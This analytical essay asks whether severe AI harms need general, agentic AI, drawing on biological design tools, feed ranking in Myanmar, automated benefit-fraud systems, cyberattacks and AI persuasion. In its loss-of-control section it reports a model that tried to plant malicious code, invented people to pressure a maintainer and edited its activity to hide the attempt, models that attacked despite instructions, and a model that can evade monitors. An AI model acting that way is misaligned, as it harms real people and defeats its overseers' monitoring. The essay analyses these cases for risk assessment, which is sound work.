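ESM3 is an AI model that works with a protein's chain of amino acids, its three-dimensional shape and its biological function. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, explain that the user enters the parts they know and the model fills in the rest, much as a language model predicts missing words. For example, a researcher can enter keywords for a function and get back a string of amino acids or a set of coordinates for the protein's shape. ESM3 can't explain how to make the protein or what to do when an experiment fails. It is narrow in the sense used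 here because all its tasks concern proteins. The EU's AI Act does not appear to regulate it in any meaningful way.

Unlike a design tool, a chatbot can explain a procedure, suggest why it went wrong and answer follow-up questions, but it mostly passes on what experts already know. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead writes that chatbots might let less skilled people carry out an attack, while some biological tools might make deadlier attacks possible.

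### A drug-discovery model in reverse

In 2020 a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to explain how drug-discovery software might be misused. The company's software, MegaSyn, generates molecules and scores them. The company normally uses toxicity data to steer it away from dangerous side effects. Two of the company's scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, reversed that aim and searched for toxic molecules similar to a well-known nerve agent.

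The software produced 40,000 molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent itself, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, a good number of which the software predicted would be more toxic than the nerve agent. Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published a commentary on the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 and briefed the White House.

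They did not make or test any of the molecules, and they decided against further computer analysis to narrow down the list. Nobody therefore knows how many of the 40,000 are as poisonous as predicted, or how many a chemist could make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice.

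The experiment is good evidence that the design step needs only a narrow tool, since no language model took part and two people supplied the goal. It is weaker evidence that such tools are dangerous, because anyone with the skill to make a nerve agent could already choose a known one. A long list of new candidates adds little unless some have an advantage over the known agents.

### Toxins, viruses and the limits of design

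A poison doesn't reproduce, so the number of victims depends on how much of it an attacker can make and release. A virus that spreads from person to person has no such limit. The 2025 report of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, treats the two very differently. National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assesses three uses of biological tools:

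- **Designing toxins.** Tools could already do this, but the resulting threat would probably be local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Tools might predict some specific features related to this, but they lacked data and could not model how many features interact.
- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No tool could do it, and the committee knew of no data that could train one.

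A local attack that killed 60 people would still be catastrophic under the American state laws, though not under OpenAI's older policy.

The finding about viruses quickly became outdated. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how researchers have since used generative models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the resulting viruses killed bacteria in the laboratory. Designing a virus that spreads among people is much harder. Scientists can test many designs on dishes of bacteria and keep the ones that work, but they have no comparable way to test how a virus spreads through a human population, and the National Academies found that models could not predict this accurately.

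Part of the remaining limit exists because developers chose to impose it. The New York Times (2026) reported that Evo, a model that generates DNA, can't produce genomes of viruses that could threaten humans because its developers took precautions. Brian Hie of Stanford University, one of the scientists involved, said they wanted to be "extra careful". Other developers might not be. Filtering a model's training data may also not be a permanent fix, since later training can restore some of what the filter removed, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members develop frontier models.

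### How many tools are worrying?

RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled a 2025 index to identify which biological tools deserve attention. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to vaccine design. They then assessed 57 of the most advanced for maturity, availability and capabilities that someone could misuse.

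RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should follow them up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the Red tools predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, which vaccine designers also want to know.

The researchers rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, or 23%, but they had picked the 57 for being advanced, so that share doesn't apply to biological tools in general. A Red rating marks a tool for closer testing and doesn't mean that anyone has shown the tool can produce a weapon.

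The finding about availability may be more important. According to Zakaria, over 60% of the 13 Red tools are open source, so at least eight. Anyone can download such a tool, and its developer can't take it back. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a later RAND report, made a similar point in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Companies keep many of their tools and data private, so she worried more about open-source tools and data, including those from universities. She also said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

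### Can DNA suppliers recognise a redesigned protein?

To make a protein from a design, a laboratory needs DNA that encodes it, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. Some of these companies use software to check each order for similarities to known dangerous sequences. This screening is one of the few points at which an outsider can stop a laboratory from making a harmful protein.

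In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI design software to create new versions of proteins of concern. The screening tools of the time could not detect these versions reliably, and thousands got through. The researchers then developed and distributed patches that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to still function.

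The whole test took place on computers. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that turning an AI-generated sequence into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the redesigned proteins might be impractical to make. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues followed up with harmless stand-in proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* because the severity of the weakness was still unclear.

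Narrow tools had therefore weakened an important safeguard for a time, without help from a general-purpose model. But the people who found the weakness were experts in protein design, and a beginner would not have known where to start.

### Do language models help beginners in the laboratory?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

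The participants attempted five tasks. Three of these together used a harmless virus to model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The numbers are so small that the result is consistent with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to succeed, and sized the trial accordingly. With the success rates they actually got, a model that doubled the odds of success would have produced a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time.

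Other measures suggest the models helped a little. In the language model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

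Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette, which is hard to describe in words. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

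In the trial, the language models replaced little of the practical knowledge that used to take decades to acquire. This weakens a common account of the danger, including that of the Belfer Center at Harvard, which thinks the most immediate risk is that language models and open-source tools will lower barriers for inexperienced people, partly by replacing such knowledge. Language models do much better when all the work is on a computer. In a study by Scale Labs and its partners, beginners with AI consistently outperformed a group with only the internet on computer-based biology tasks, and outperformed trained experts on several of them.

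The trial's models date from mid-2025, and much better ones have come out since. Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. Two months later, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the second judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Neither judgment shows how well a beginner would do laboratory work with help from one of these models.

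### Experts and beginners

Anthropic's division between known and new weapons is also useful for sorting attackers, because an expert and a beginner get stuck at different points.

| | Known agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Needs no AI, though a general-purpose model may save time | A narrow design tool, followed by many experiments |
| Beginner | A general-purpose model for guidance, plus practical skill | A general-purpose model to operate the design tool, plus practical skill and experiments |

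Halstead estimates that thousands of people can already create viruses from scratch without AI. They need neither a chatbot nor a design tool to make a dangerous virus that already exists. The risk that narrow tools add is that an expert could make something worse. Transformer argues that a malicious expert would need only a model with powerful biological capabilities to develop a new weapon. That seems right about the AI, since the expert's plan would remain largely intact without a general-purpose model. But the expert would also need to run experiments, because a design is a prediction, and the National Academies stressed that AI does not remove the need to test it.

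A design tool alone is of little use to beginners, because they need some knowledge of biology and programming to operate it and understand its output. Losing the general-purpose model would leave them without a guide, like the lone attacker in Carlini's example.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that focusing on beginners is a mistake if the concern is the very worst outcomes, and that the trial therefore did not measure what matters most. The table gives this view some support, because the new agents that might be worse than anything in nature are in the column where expertise counts most. But there are far more beginners than experts, so even a small improvement in beginners' chances could matter if enough of them wanted to do harm.

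General-purpose models are also starting to operate the narrow tools. RAND tested whether AI agents could choose the right biological tool for a task, navigate its code and carry out basic operations with it. The Frontier Model Forum says agents can already do these first steps with several tools. It expects agents to help people with less training use the tools and to let experts combine several in one project. If agents get good at this, a beginner would have access to the same designs as an expert, and the two rows of the table would differ mainly in practical skill.

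### Is laboratory work still the main obstacle?

Researchers disagree about how much the overall risk rises when design becomes easier. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective, and they cite Peppin and colleagues, who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more worried, but their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, is about general-purpose models.

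Simple arithmetic shows why both sides can be partly right. Suppose a skilled group must succeed at seven steps and has an even chance at each. Its overall chance is one in 128. A tool that made one step certain would raise this to one in 64, and a tool that made four steps certain would raise it to one in eight. A beginner with a one in 20 chance of completing the laboratory work, roughly the rate in the trial, would have at most a one in 20 chance overall, even if AI made every other step certain.

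The trial probably overstates what a real beginner could do, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and simplified versions of some tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention. On the other hand, each participant had only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, while a determined person could spend years.

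Practical skill and materials still look like the main obstacle for beginners, but less so for the thousands of people who already have the skill. Their ability to create a new pandemic virus is limited partly because nobody can yet predict how a design would spread, and a better narrow model could change that without any progress in general-purpose AI. Current evidence supports the conclusion that narrow tools can help an expert design a toxin that does local harm, but no one has shown that they can help design a pandemic pathogen.

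Automation could make the lack of hands-on laboratory skill less of an obstacle for everyone. Some laboratories already let customers run experiments remotely on robotic equipment, and the Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to use these laboratories more. Their customers don't need manual skill or the ability to recognize healthy cells, so it would matter a great deal whether the laboratories check customers' identities and what they ask to have made.

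## Can scoring and ranking software do severe harm?

The software that orders social media posts or checks benefit claims does damage because it reaches millions of people and because some officials treat its output as proof. Its task is much easier than that of a biological design tool, which is dangerous because it does something difficult well. Scoring and ranking software often does its easier task badly, and some of it isn't AI at all.

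### How a feed chooses its posts

Facebook gives every post a score for each user and shows the highest scores first. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes how this works from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, took to the US Congress. The software predicts how likely the user is to engage with a post, and separately how likely they are to pass it on. A simplified version would be

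score = *a* × chance of a like + *b* × chance of a comment + *c* × chance of a share

where the company chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose they are 1, 5 and 10. A recipe that has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share scores 0.20. A rumour about a local crime, with chances of 4%, 4% and 3%, scores 0.54. The rumour gets fewer than half as many likes but goes to the top of the feed.

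The software can do this without understanding what either post means. It also can't distinguish approval from disgust, so a comment from someone who hates a post can count in the post's favour. According to one of the leaked documents, from 2019, outrage and misinformation are more likely to spread, and the company's measures of misinformation and hate improved when it experimentally removed the predictions about sharing.

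Activists in Myanmar ran into this problem by accident. After deadly riots in Mandalay in 2014, which followed a false rape accusation on Facebook, the company gave users flower stickers to put on hateful posts in protest. According to one of the people involved, the ranking software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post and showed the post to more people.

### Facebook and the Rohingya

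In August 2017 Myanmar's army began attacking villages of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. A year later, the United Nations fact-finding mission reported that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh and that an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths was conservative. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled nine to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the six dissenting judges accepted that the army had committed serious violations but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment might also explain them.

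The UN mission wrote that for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. The army used it heavily. According to Solomon's *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (2026), the court examined a network of 43 pages that the military ran or was linked to. In the second half of 2017, 36 of those pages carried more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech, and the page of the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers.

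It is well established that the army spread hatred on Facebook while it was killing people. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) treats anti-Rohingya hate speech as one factor in deciding whether Myanmar intended genocide. Solomon reports that the judges found the campaign helped create an atmosphere conducive to the violence, but that they rejected the claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide, by 14 votes to one. Meta, Facebook's owner, was not a party to the case, and the court had no power to rule on its conduct.

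It is harder to show that the ranking software made the violence worse. Amnesty International concludes that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm because its software promoted the posts as well as hosting them. The evidence for promotion is strong for Facebook as a whole but thin for Myanmar in 2017. Most of the leaked documents date from 2019 or later. According to one from 2020 about Myanmar, over 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, a monk known for hatred of Muslims, came from Facebook playing it automatically after another video. For 2017, Amnesty International relies mainly on witnesses, such as an aid worker who remembered that the vilest posts got the most attention and that calls for calm never appeared. The UN mission called the role of social media "significant", but one of its three members later told Amnesty International that it had no information about how the ranking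 worked. The mission asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

Amnesty International cites a study of Rwanda that suggests what such evidence might look like. The economist David Yanagizawa compared villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hatred before and during the 1994 genocide with villages that could not. He found 65% to 77% more killings in the villages with a signal. Amnesty International has no similar comparison for Facebook. The Rwandan result makes it more plausible that propaganda in Myanmar cost lives, but it also weakens the case against ranking in particular, because a radio station sends everyone the same programme.

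Without the ranking software, users would have seen posts in chronological order. The general's followers would still have received his posts, and the army would still have had the two infantry divisions it flew into the region that August. The ranking probably showed hateful posts to people who had not asked for them and made it seem that everyone shared the hatred, but nobody can say how many of the deaths resulted from this.

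Meta admitted in 2018 that it hadn't been doing enough to stop people using Facebook to incite violence. That year it banned Myanmar's commander-in-chief and hired dozens of Burmese-speaking moderators, up from one in mid-2014. This approach treats the problem as one of removing posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2020 that the company found about 94% of the hate speech it took down before any user reported it. Meta had estimated internally in 2019 that it acted against about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be right, because the first leaves out everything the company never found.

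When Amnesty International asked what Meta had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred, the company declined to answer because of lawsuits. In one of these, two women whose villages were destroyed have asked a US federal appeals court to rehear their case about Facebook's algorithms, and Meta opposes this, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The central issue is Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

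### How a mismatch becomes a debt

A benefits agency can take people's money, whereas a feed only influences people, who can ignore it. The agency's software compares two sets of records, or gives each claim a risk score, and picks out the cases that look wrong. The agency then writes to the claimant, who has a few weeks to prove that nothing is wrong. If the claimant doesn't reply, or no longer has the papers, the agency treats the discrepancy as a debt, even though the software has found only a difference between two numbers. The agency sometimes adds a penalty, and it collects the money from wages, tax refunds or future benefits.

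Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, shows that software can do severe harm with very little computing. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office reported earnings for the whole year. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had declared.

A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then claim benefits for six months and correctly report no income. The software divides the A$26,000 evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and has to find old payslips to prove otherwise. This calculation involves no AI. It is accurate only for people whose pay hardly varies, and few people who move in and out of work have such steady pay.

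The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Officials had known of serious problems since early 2017, when they acknowledged that about a fifth of the people who received letters owed nothing. The government stopped averaging in late 2019, when it faced a test case it expected to lose, and announced refunds in 2020. A royal commission reported in 2023, after hearing from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while the government pursued them for debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

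Michigan's unemployment agency went further and accused people of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, began operating in October 2013. When an employer's records didn't match a worker's claim, MiDAS sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account the person had stopped using. A worker who didn't answer could be found guilty of fraud without any official reviewing the case, and then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a period when they had worked for only part of it. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data.

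The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed the cases. About 40,000 findings had been made by the software alone, and 85% of them were wrong. The agency had refunded about $21 million by 2017. The victims' lawsuit ended in a $20 million settlement in 2022, nine years after the system began.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did involve machine learning. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score claims for the risk of error, and an official checked the claims with the highest scores. Another Amnesty International report, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that the model counted lacking Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that the official was not told why a claim had scored highly. A parent who had missed a signature or a small payment could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

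Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the authorities have since recognised roughly 40,000. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and officials were still working through claims in 2025. An error rate would not measure this harm well, because many of the families had made a small mistake and the injustice was in the size of the punishment.

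### A small error rate and a large population

Even a much better system than MiDAS could do a lot of damage. Suppose an agency checks one million people, 2% of whom have been overpaid. If its software flags 90% of the overpaid people and 3% of everyone else, it will flag 18,000 people correctly and 29,400 wrongly.

| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Paid correctly | 980,000 | 29,400 |
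| Total | 1,000,000 | 47,400 |

About 62% of the letters go to people who owe nothing, for the same reason that face matching can produce mostly false alerts. A police officer can check a false alert by comparing two faces and let the person go, but someone who gets a letter has to disprove the match. If half of the 29,400 people who owe nothing can't find their payslips or never see the letter, 14,700 people will pay debts they don't owe. At $2,000 each, they will pay $29.4 million in total.

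The agency could check the cases itself. At two hours each, the 47,400 cases would take about 56 employees a full year, which would cost about $4.5 million at $80,000 per employee. The agency would still recover $36 million from the people who really were overpaid, but it would lose the other $29.4 million. An agency under orders to save money therefore has a reason not to check.

### Would it have happened anyway?

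The objection that these were failures of government, and that the computers were incidental, has considerable merit. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that income averaging might be unlawful, and a clerk could have done the same division by hand. Dutch officials and judges upheld the rule that made parents repay everything, and some of the worst-treated families came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childcare agency without using the risk model. Michigan's legislature had set the fourfold penalty.

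Michigan staff had taken some part in about 22,600 other fraud findings from the same period, and a review found that 44% of those were wrong. Human involvement seems to have cut the error rate by about half, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The rate was still unacceptably high, so the agency was at fault as well as the software.

Automation mainly changed the scale. Australian officials had been looking into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but under Robodebt the government was reportedly sending 20,000 letters a week. At the old rate, staff would have needed more than 20 years to reach 433,000 people, and somebody would probably have noticed the mistake long before then. Most of the saving came from work that officers stopped doing. They used to ask employers for payslips, but the new system left that to the person accused.

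Software also makes the same mistake every time. That is why the error spread so far, but it also made the damage easier to undo. Once the government accepted the error, it could search its records for every debt that relied on averaging. Thousands of separate misjudgments by clerks would have been much harder to find.

### How severe were these harms?

The table compares the size of each harm with the three scales, leaving aside whether the laws would cover this kind of software.

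| | OpenAI's 2025 policy | American state laws | MIT FutureTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Met | Met | At least "Severe" |
| Robodebt | Not met | Doubtful | "Severe" |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Not met | Doubtful | "Severe" |
| Michigan | Not met | Not met | "Substantial" |

The killing in Myanmar meets every threshold, but how much ranking contributed to it is unknown, so it would be wrong to count all 10,000 deaths as harm from a feed. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a narrow tool helped a government prepare the public for mass murder.

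Software is much more clearly linked to harm in the benefit systems, but the harm is smaller. Robodebt's unlawful claims came to about US$1.3 billion, which is above the states' $1 billion threshold, but it collected little more than half that amount, and hundreds of thousands of letters sent over several years are hardly a single incident. The Dutch case reaches "Severe" because compensation runs to billions of euros. Neither case involved mass death or a very large economic loss, so calling them severe in the sense used here depends on the loss of rights. Robodebt comes closest, because the state took money from hundreds of thousands of people without a legal basis and made them prove their innocence. Unlike the detainees in Xinjiang, though, they kept their liberty and could eventually sue. In a country without independent courts, a similar system that controlled food rations or permission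 to travel could do far more harm without any better software.

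## Which severe harms do need general, agentic AI?

Some of the AI harms that people fear most would come from systems that nobody could switch off, or that planned and carried out attacks by themselves. By contrast, the Australian government ended Robodebt's income averaging by deciding to stop. Narrow tools can do part of the work of an attack, but they can't change the plan when something goes wrong.

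### Losing control of an AI system

In the usual account of how people could lose control, which Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, calls a power-seeking threat model, highly capable future systems acquire power and then use it to kill or disempower humanity. Broken into steps, it might go like this:

1. People give an AI system a goal, and access to computers, money or other people.
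2. The system pursues the goal in a way they would not have approved.
3. They notice and try to stop it.
4. The system gets round them, for example by hiding its activity, and finds another way each time they block it.
5. It gains so much power that they can no longer stop it.

Narrow software can easily reach the third step. Facebook's ranking software kept users engaged partly by promoting outrage, but the company could have changed the weights at any time, and the software could not have detected the change. No narrow tool can do the fourth step, because people trying to stop a system might cut its power, rewrite its code or go to court, and the system would need a different response to each.

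The closest thing to real evidence of such behaviour comes from a test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a security challenge on a simulated network. The models could use the internet, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

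In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. In some runs, a configuration error had made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed. Although Mythos 5 worked around an outsider who was blocking it, it did not resist the people running it, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

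One innocent explanation is that the model treated everyone it met online as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) by replaying the situation in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four pieces, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, the models said an attack would do harm.

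These replays are evidence against the innocent explanation but don't rule it out, since a model may recognise a replay as a simulation too. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, out of this comparison for that reason. They also suspected that a newer Claude model behaved better partly because it recognised it was being tested. AISI (2026) argues that the findings matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks.

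Problems may also get harder to notice. Companies monitor models partly by reading the models' written reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor can miss an attack if that reasoning wrongly describes the victim as simulated. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to, though it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. There is now evidence that models have used forbidden means and have some ability to hide, but there is no evidence of a model that its operators could not shut down.

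### A cyberattack with and without general AI

Computer attacks have done severe harm without any AI, at least by the lower thresholds. In 2017 WannaCry, a program that copied itself between computers, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, a figure Bales cites. NotPetya, a similar program released a month later, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide by the White House's estimate. That is ten times the threshold in the American state laws but well below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's older policy.

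| Step | Narrow version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | People choose, or the program hits whatever it reaches | People state a broad aim and the system chooses |
| Find a weakness | Experts, with scanning software | The system |
| Break in and spread | A program with fixed instructions | The system, in a different way for each target |
| Respond when something fails | Experts write a new version | The system tries another approach at once |

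The last row matters most. A researcher stopped most of WannaCry's spread within hours by registering an internet address that the program checked before it ran. The program could not react, so its makers would have had to release a new one, whereas a system with general agency could have looked for a way around this itself.

In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its policy. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High", according to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no model had reached this level before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

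- the model can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention
- the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the first. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks. It also used two unknown flaws during a test meant to measure its ability to exploit publicly known ones. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate, because a Critical rating delayed the release and required the company to add safeguards.

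The second condition is closer to what AISI tests on simulated networks, where an agent has to complete a whole attack by itself. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed the attack on another, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. These rates probably overstate the chance of success against a real target, which may have staff who notice the intruder.

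Agents have also broken into real systems by themselves. In the summer of 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported four incidents in tests run by one of its evaluation partners, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions described a simulation. Anthropic then searched its records, including a closer review of 9.2 million transcripts, and found no other cases as serious.

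After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra is more dangerous in an attacker's hands but apparently less likely to start an attack by itself. OpenAI therefore treats misuse and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe harm that need separate safeguards.

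A cyberattack with no person involved needs general, agentic AI by definition. Whether a severely harmful attack needs it depends on the scale. NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage with narrow tools and a few skilled people. An attack that caused hundreds of billions would probably need either a state's workforce or a system like Astra with its safeguards removed. Suppose ten experts need six months to break into one well-protected system. Attacking 100 such systems in a year would then take 500 experts, which a major power might have but a criminal gang would not.

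### Automating AI research

An AI company could use its models to develop better models, which would then do the next round of research faster. This could become harmful if abilities advanced faster than anyone could test or control them, or if one company gained a lead that no government could check. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its highest threshold for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

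Narrow tools already help with this research, for example by searching for the best training settings or arranging circuits on a chip. But they can't decide what to do when an experiment gives a puzzling result. The researcher may need to fix the code, collect different data or abandon the idea, and the choice depends on the purpose of the whole project.

That gap limits how much narrow tools can speed things up. If they did a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, then

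speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Automating 40% of the work would make research about 1.7 times as fast. A fivefold speed-up would require automating 80%, including much of the judgment. The same arithmetic is also a reason to doubt that general AI would cause an explosion of progress. If 20% of research time is spent waiting for scarce computer chips to run experiments, research can't go more than five times as fast, however clever the researchers are, unless they find ways to learn as much from less computing.

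OpenAI's staff already delegate a lot of work to its coding agent. One of the company's safety tests drew on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of the agent. That number doesn't show how much the agent sped up research. The events of 2026 are better evidence of whether people can still slow research down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training after the Hugging Face incident, and a longer delay to its largest planned run. If a monitor now reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the activity being monitored.

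So people could still stop the research, though they would give up a lot by doing so. But OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If models ran the experiments as well, staff with 30 minutes to judge an alert might be reviewing experiments that none of them had designed.

### Does mass persuasion need a large model?

Propaganda that changed the minds of a whole population could help a government take away people's rights. Researchers disagree about how capable a model would have to be to produce such propaganda. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set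 position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, but later training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because their later training differed.

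Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make a small model more persuasive. They had Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, which they had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked the reply to send. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, similar to the 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o was trained with roughly 50 times as much compute, which on the overall trend corresponds to an advantage of about 2.7 points.

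The small model wrote the messages, but the second model, which chose among them at every turn, was a version of GPT-4o, a large model. When the researchers instead trained the small model to work alone, using about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, it did not become significantly more persuasive. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that somebody with only a laptop could match a frontier model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mentions other research in which a small model surpassed models like GPT-4 after learning from another model's explanations of why some tweets were more persuasive than others.

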